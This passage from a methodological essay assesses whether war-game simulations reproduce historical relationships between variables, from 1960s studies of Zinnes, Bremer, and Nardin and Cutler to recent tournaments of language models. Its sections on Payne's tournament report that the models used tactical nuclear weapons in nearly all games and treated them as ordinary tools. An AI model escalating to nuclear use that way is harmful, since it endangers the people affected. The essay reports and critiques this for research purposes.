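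If the role-play scores as well as the direct forecast, or improves it when the two are averaged, the simulated leaders have captured something about the real ones. If it scores much worse, playing out the crisis has made the model's predictions less accurate, and a commander who wants to know what Beijing will do should ask the model directly. The role-play will probably err by predicting too much action, because players in these games act on almost every turn, whereas real governments often do nothing for weeks.

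To set up such a test, the designer has to give the simulation a calendar, because a forecast about 31 August makes no sense unless each turn represents a known amount of time. Hermann and colleagues similarly pointed out that if a theory concerns single diplomatic acts but the records come in monthly totals, the totals hide the variation that matters. The designer must also fix the rules of adjudication before the outcome is known, or the temptation to adjust them afterwards will be strong.

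The test would assess simulations only on the kinds of events its questions cover. Brewer observed that extrapolating a trend works well as long as a complex system is largely inert and nothing unexpected changes it from outside. Many forecasting questions concern such systems, so a forecaster can do quite well on them by assuming that things will go on roughly as before, but in a crisis that assumption may fail. Good scores on questions about ambassadors and truces would justify some trust in simulated leaders on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder. There is almost nothing to score on the upper rungs, since no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

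## Comparing relationships between variables with the historical record

A simulation that gets individual events wrong may still reproduce relationships between variables. Hermann's fifth criterion, hypothesis validity, covers this. A researcher picks a relationship, such as "governments are hostile to those that are hostile to them", measures it among real states and looks for it in the simulation. The simulation does not have to reproduce particular events, such as the Russian mobilisation of July 1914. Its nations need not stand for particular countries, so researchers can use runs that others made for another purpose, and no player can spoil the test by recognising the crisis.

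Comparing relationships between variables with the historical record is less demanding than testing event validity, because a simulation can reproduce a relationship and still get most details wrong. For example, rich nations might trade more than poor ones both in a simulation and in history, even if the simulation had the wrong wars, alliances and leaders. A single match is therefore weak evidence, and the researchers who used this test in the 1960s checked dozens of relationships.

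### Hostility in 1914 and in a nuclear future

*A Comparison of Hostile Behavior of Decision-Makers in Simulate and Historical Data* (Zinnes, 1966) compares Brody's INS runs on the spread of nuclear weapons with the diplomatic documents of 1914. Students leading seven invented nations in a nuclear age have little in common with the cabinets of 1914, so a relationship that appears in both is unlikely to be specific to either.

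She tested more than a dozen hypotheses about hostility and alliances, about half of which Brody had already tested on his runs. Some predicted that governments would see less hostility in their allies than in other nations, and express less towards them. Others predicted that a government would perceive unfriendliness when another expressed hostility towards it, and would express hostility in turn when it perceived unfriendliness, so that hostility between two governments could reinforce itself.

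The unit of analysis was a directed pair of nations, so Germany's hostility towards Russia was separate from Russia's towards Germany. Brody's seven nations make 42 such pairs, 18 within alliances and 24 between them. Zinnes counted a hypothesis as holding in both the simulation and 1914 if the result was statistically significant in both, whatever its size, and compared the sizes separately. The links between expressing and perceiving hostility held in both, as did the difference between allies and non-allies.

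However, the hostility measures for the simulation and for 1914 were different. Brody had scored expressed hostility in the simulation with an index devised by the psychologist Timothy Leary. Nobody had coded the 1914 documents for all the themes the index needs, so Zinnes counted hostile statements instead. To check whether the index and the counts measured the same thing, she compared them on the simulation's messages. They should have agreed closely, since the index drew on the three hostile themes she was counting, but the correlations were small and negative for each theme and for their sum.

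Worse, when Zinnes repeated Brody's tests with the counts, most of the support for the hypotheses disappeared. The simulation matched 1914 when she used the index for one and counts for the other, but mostly did not when she used counts for both. She reported this but could not explain it.

One possible explanation is that allies write to each other more. Suppose a nation sends its ally 100 messages, 10 of them hostile, and its enemy 12 messages, 6 of them hostile. The ally receives more hostile messages, but a much larger share of the messages to the enemy are hostile (50% against 10%). If Leary's index reflected the balance of hostile and friendly messages, it would behave like the share and might well be the better measure. But allies also wrote to each other constantly in 1914, so it would still be unclear why simple counts worked there.

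The number of successful hypotheses also overstates the evidence, because many of them overlap. Dean Pruitt pointed out to Zinnes that if governments both perceive and express more hostility across alliance lines, the same pairs of governments will score high on both measures, so the two will correlate automatically. By his reasoning, eight of the hypotheses largely followed from others. Zinnes replied that the implication runs only one way, so each test could still fail separately, and she added tests that removed the overlap.

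Zinnes took her historical data from a single crisis, that of 1914, which researchers chose partly because its records are unusually full. The governments of Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia fell, and their successors published the old regimes' papers to discredit them. Britain and France then looked as if they had something to hide, so they published most of theirs. Zinnes warned that 1914 might be atypical because it ended in war. Leaders may behave differently in quiet times, in crises that end peacefully or in another era, so she called her results only suggestive. She also wanted more runs of the simulation.

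### Relationships that the INS failed to produce

Three years later, Nardin and Cutler used a stricter standard, comparing the size of the correlations in the INS with those among real states. Ten of the 21 correlations differed greatly, and all ten were high among real states and low in the INS. The simulation had left out relationships but had not produced any strong ones that were absent among real states.

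Nardin and Cutler treated the ten as mispredictions and looked for the variables responsible, so that someone could revise the model. There are also two less damaging explanations. Noise weakens correlations:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If two kinds of behaviour truly correlate at .60 and each measure has a reliability of .60, the observed correlation is only .36. Erratic students could therefore hide a relationship that the rules and roles would otherwise produce. The other explanation is that real states differ much more in size than half a dozen invented nations do. The United States does more of nearly everything than Luxembourg does, so trade, visits and protests rise and fall together across real states.

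Whatever the cause, the positive findings of an INS study deserve more trust than its negative ones. Hermann's players, for example, hardly responded to the balance of capabilities, but a missing relationship is the kind of result that the INS tended to get wrong.

### Bremer's forty-two relationships

Bremer asked whether large simulated nations behaved like large real ones. He thought it would be fruitless to ask whether any simulated nation behaved like the United States. He examined how size, economic development and accountability (how far leaders must answer to the population) each related to 14 kinds of behaviour, including riots, coups, investment, defence spending, trade and diplomatic threats.

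For each of these 42 relationships, Bremer calculated a partial correlation, which measures how two variables vary together when the other two attributes are held constant. He did this for 41 real countries, for the 120 nations in his 24 SIPER worlds and for 30 nations in six runs of the INS. He counted a match if a correlation was significant at the 10% level with the same sign in both the simulation and the real countries, or significant in neither.

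SIPER matched the real countries on 27 of the 42 relationships (64%), and the INS matched them on 20 (48%). Both matched on 14, only SIPER on 13, only the INS on 6, and neither on 9.

A simulation whose results were unrelated to real politics would still score some matches by chance. The number depends on how many results are blank, meaning that there is no significant relationship, since two blanks count as a match. The following table assumes that the share of blanks is the same in the simulation and the world, that positive and negative relationships are equally common, and that the 42 results are independent.

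| Share with no significant relationship | Matches expected by chance | Probability of 20 or more (INS) | Probability of 27 or more (SIPER) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 14 | 4% | under 0.01% |
| One half | 16 | 12% | 0.05% |
| 60% | 18 | 37% | 0.7% |

SIPER clearly did better than chance, but the INS may not have. On the middle assumption, SIPER was 43% of the way from chance to a perfect score, and the INS was 16% of the way. The true probabilities are higher than those in the table because several of the behaviours are closely related. For example, defence spending, the share of output spent on defence and the size of the armed forces will often succeed or fail together.

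The scoring also depended on sample size. With a two-sided test, a correlation has to reach about .27 to be significant among the 41 real countries, .15 among 120 SIPER nations and .32 among 30 INS nations. A correlation of .30 in both the real world and the INS would therefore count as a relationship only in the real world. Bremer also tested whether the correlations themselves differed significantly, which avoids this particular error.

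The 120 SIPER nations consisted of five types, repeated in 24 worlds. Each type started with the same resources and kept the same rates of production in every world, and the two largest were also the most productive. With so few types, it is hard to separate the effect of size from the effect of development, however many copies there are.

A failed test can help identify which rule in a model to revise. Real countries that devoted less to consumption mostly devoted more to investment, whereas in SIPER they devoted more to defence. Bremer suspected that this mismatch came from the rule for a government that has promised more resources than it has. If a government wants to spend 80% of its resources on consumption, 20% on investment and 20% on defence, the rule cuts each by a sixth, so consumption loses four times as much as defence. He proposed giving consumption a higher priority and running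 the model again.

Forty-two separate results may still not add up to a theory. Thorson recalled the psychologist Allen Newell's complaint that researchers were playing "twenty questions with nature", collecting answers to small either-or questions in the hope that together they would explain something. Newell preferred complete working models such as the INS. Judging such a model by a list of correlations raises the same problem, because the model could match most of the list and still combine the relationships wrongly.

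### A year or a decade

Bremer's correlations compared nations only in the seventh period of each run. To compare change over time, he had to decide how long a period lasted, which the rules did not specify.

If a period stood for a year, SIPER's worlds changed much faster than the Western countries had in recent years, and looked more like countries preparing for a major war. The share of income spent on defence grew by 7.1% a period in the slowest arms race, which would double it in about ten years, and by 31.4% in the fastest, which would double it in about two and a half. If a period stood for a decade, the doubling would take about 100 years in the slowest and 25 in the fastest, and the fit was better. Bremer concluded that the model suited long trends better than short-term changes.

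It is risky to choose the time scale after seeing which one fits, since almost any trend will match some part of history if its time scale can be adjusted freely. Treating each period as a decade also meant that ten periods would last a century, during which SIPER kept its nations' productivity constant. Bremer acknowledged that such constants were too rigid for so long a span.

The same question applies to a crisis game whose turns have no fixed length. If each of Payne's turns is a day, a nuclear strike on turn 4 is a crisis that got out of control within days. If each is a month, the leaders have had months to think, and the strike should be compared with different historical cases.

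### Payne's support for Schelling, Kahn and Jervis

Payne reports that the tournament supports several classic theories, including Thomas Schelling's work on how commitments make threats believable, Kahn's escalation ladder and Jervis's account of misperception. Jensen and colleagues already repeat the claim in their survey of earlier work, writing that the models' behaviour fits several classic theories of strategy.

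Much of the evidence is what the models wrote. Claude reasoned explicitly about commitment in 85% of its games, Gemini in 71% and GPT-5.2 in 62%. The models also wrote about rungs and ladders, although Payne notes that the prompts already mentioned an "action rung" and "escalation control". Such counts measure the models' vocabulary, but hypothesis validity requires that two variables vary together in the games and also among real states.

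Some of the claims have this form. Kahn held that the side more willing to escalate gains an advantage, and in the tournament the bolder side often won. But the rules of Payne's game reward escalation with territory, so this result was almost certain. Bremer had similarly used Zinnes's results to write SIPER's equation for hostility, so if SIPER's governments answer hostility with hostility, that does not add support for her finding.

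The three models misjudged one another, but they did not share a pattern of misjudgment that could be compared with the pattern among leaders. GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents' next actions by an average of 43 points on Payne's scale, Gemini overestimated them by 55, and Claude was nearly unbiased. Payne also lists an "optimism bias" of 135 to 179 points for all three models, but this is the average error on only those turns when a model underestimated its opponent, so it would be positive for any forecaster who was ever too low.

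The finding that mutual credibility speeds up conflict rests largely on the three games in which a model played itself. Two copies of Claude found each other highly credible, reached the nuclear level on turn 4 and finished on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but they never went beyond nuclear signalling and played all 40 turns. Two copies of Gemini distrusted each other and reached the nuclear level on turn 1. The pair with the least credibility escalated first, so the relationship is doubtful even inside the simulation.

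Payne has far more data on deterrence. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions, and Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred. But judging whether nuclear actions affected de-escalation also requires the rate after conventional actions. If that rate was 10%, the nuclear actions were fairly effective, but if it was 40%, they made de-escalation less likely.

It is also hard to say what results would have counted against some of the theories. Payne treats GPT-5.2's losses despite its larger nuclear arsenal as evidence against structural realism, but elsewhere he treats the same losses as evidence for John Mearsheimer's version of realism, in which rivals exploit states that show restraint. Strategists have written so much, and disagree so widely, that almost any result will be consistent with one of their theories.

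The games do support a relationship between the player and the outcome. In one scenario about an alliance, Claude and Gemini came within two rungs of all-out nuclear war in 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 stayed at nuclear signalling for 40 turns. This is useful knowledge about the three models, but it does not show whether human leaders differ from one another as much. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, which also tests ideas from international relations theory, says that its main aim is not to claim that models behave as human decision-makers or states do.

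### Theory in the training data

Even a clear relationship between variables in the games might come from theorists' writings in the model's training data. The model may only be repeating Schelling and Kahn, just as it may only be repeating Jervis. The games' agreement with a theory would then show only that the model was trained on text about it.

The objection is serious, but it does not make all agreement worthless. The training data also include newspapers, memoirs and histories of what governments did, and a model could have learned a real regularity from those. To tell whether it did or is only reproducing a theory, researchers can look for cases in which a famous theory and the historical data disagree. If the model's output matches the theory in those cases, the model is probably reproducing it. If the output matches the data, and few writers have remarked on the discrepancy, that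 explanation is much less plausible.

Payne gives three replies to a closely related criticism, that the scenarios' resemblance to the Cold War led the models to imitate it. First, he argues that some historical grounding is desirable, because a crisis unlike anything in the training data would test a different and less useful ability. Second, each model played both sides and kept the same style on both. Third, the models behaved very differently from one another, whereas imitating the Cold War should have led them all to manage escalation carefully and stop short of nuclear use.

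Switching sides does show that the models were not simply casting one state as the United States and the other as the Soviet Union. It does not show whether they were applying theory, since a model can apply Schelling from either side. The third reply is stronger, because the models should have resembled each other more if one script had driven them all. Still, different models may draw on different parts of the same literature, which includes both cautious crisis managers and advocates of the madman's bluff. The reply also weakens the tournament's support for theories meant to hold for states in general, if behaviour depends mainly on which model is playing.

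This objection applies less to findings that go against the texts. But it is hard to know what the texts as a whole would lead one to expect. Panda and Reddie think the texts lean towards coercion, in which case nuclear escalation is not surprising.

### Eighty years without nuclear use

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued that leaders have refrained from using nuclear weapons since 1945 not only because they feared retaliation but also because of a taboo, a deep sense that such use is wrong. Payne regards the tournament as a challenge to this view. Tactical nuclear use was nearly universal, the models threatened strategic attack in 76% of the games, and Claude and Gemini usually discussed nuclear weapons as instruments like any other. GPT-5.2 was a partial exception because it tried to limit its strikes to military targets and avoid cities.

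When the simulated nations in Bremer's SIPER bought arms instead of factories, he concluded that the simulation was wrong. Payne treats a match between simulation and theory as support for the theory and a mismatch as a challenge to it, so his comparison can never show that the simulation is wrong. The simplest interpretation of the mismatch is that the language models lack something that restrains people, which Payne also considers. He notes that fear weighed heavily on Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and a model that reasons about nuclear war in the abstract may not inherit a taboo that depends on horror.

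Payne's other interpretation is that the historical record is misleading because of what he calls survivorship bias. Nuclear weapons have not been used in any crisis between great powers in about 80 years, but perhaps the crises that would have broken the taboo never happened, or ended well by luck.

A record of zero limits the possible rate more tightly the more real crises resembled the games. By the same arithmetic as for Claude's lack of all-out wars, a single comparable crisis would be compatible with any rate up to 95%, so the record could hardly rule out even Payne's headline rate. Two comparable crises would rule out rates above 78%, ten would rule out rates above 26%, and thirty would rule out rates above about 10%.

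The low end of the range for Payne's result was about 77%, so three comparable crises without nuclear use would be enough to suggest that the games don't resemble the real world. Candidates are the Cuban missile crisis, the Sino-Soviet border fighting of 1969 and the 1999 Kargil war between India and Pakistan. One objection is that no nuclear power in these crises was about to lose everything, as players often are in the games. But if no real crisis is comparable, we can't learn from the historical record whether the taboo would hold in one. We can't learn it from the games either until someone has shown that their players resemble leaders.

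Survivorship bias in the strict sense applies mainly to all-out war, which might leave nobody to record it. Most of the nuclear use in the tournament stopped short of that, and many people would survive a limited tactical strike to write about it. If leaders behaved as the models did, we should therefore expect to have records of limited nuclear strikes.

A better test of the taboo would vary whether the opponent can strike back. Players who hold back only against a nuclear-armed opponent are probably deterred, while those who also hold back against a defenceless one have some other reason. The opponent in the oranium game in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* is defenceless, so any restraint there can't come from fear of retaliation. It could come from a norm in the training texts or from the developer's safety training. Some models chose differently when they reasoned in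 Japanese, which suggests that the texts play some part.

### Testing against coded crises

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) assumes that questions of foreign policy have no measurable right answer. This is usually true of a single decision; nobody can prove, for example, what Kennedy should have done. But the historical record shows how hundreds of governments acted under different conditions, so researchers can test whether a model's choices change with those conditions in the same way.

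The International Crisis Behavior project has coded crises from 1918 onward, including what triggered each crisis, how each state responded and how violent the crisis became. A researcher could use these data to measure how much the severity of responses increases as triggers rise from a verbal threat to an armed attack. The researcher could then run a simulation with the same range of triggers and compare its relationship between trigger and response with the historical one.

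The older studies suggest several precautions. The same people should code the games and the historical cases by the same rules, if possible without knowing which is which. Otherwise the match may depend on the measure, as it did for Zinnes. The researcher should fix the length of a turn and choose the relationships before the first run, and should report how many matches chance would produce. The most valuable relationships to test are those that theorists have written little about and those on which theory and data disagree. Testing against crises coded after the model was trained would be better still, because the dataset and the articles about it are probably in the training data.

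There are enough ordinary crises for this comparison. Detecting a correlation of .30 with 80% probability takes about 85 cases, and distinguishing .30 from .50 takes about 275 in each sample. Crises between nuclear powers are much too rare, so the test would again be strongest at lower levels of escalation.

Psychologists already make comparisons of this kind. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of how researchers validate simulated people, describes a study, whose title begins "Not Yet", that gave questionnaires to language models and to people. It compared the average answers and also the correlations among them, much as Nardin and Cutler did for nations. In international relations, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compares models with people who played the same multi-round simulations. This tests the players but does not use the historical record.

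Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, come closer. They had eight language models play the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in 3,604 games about a dispute over Greenland. They derived their hypotheses from formal models and stated them in advance. As predicted, all eight language models became more escalatory when the prompt presented an American takeover as a real possibility. Prompts that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation back almost to its usual level, at least in English.

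They also sorted the models' actions into the categories of the International Crisis Behavior project and compared them with territorial disputes involving the superpowers between 1945 and 2015. This is the right kind of evidence, but comparing how often each action occurs can show only whether the models' mix of actions is realistic. Testing hypothesis validity also requires checking whether that mix changes with circumstances as it does among states, for instance whether both governments and models become more hostile when an ally threatens them.

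Adl and Williams' method could supply such a test. From each model's choices, they estimate how much weight it gives to material gain, reciprocity, equality, norms and keeping commitments. They suggest that repeated American attempts to acquire Greenland, from the 1860s to 2025, fit a player who cares a great deal about gain and little about norms, but five episodes concerning the same island can't establish that. A researcher could estimate the same weights from the coded choices of real governments in many disputes, then compare them with those of a model in the same role.
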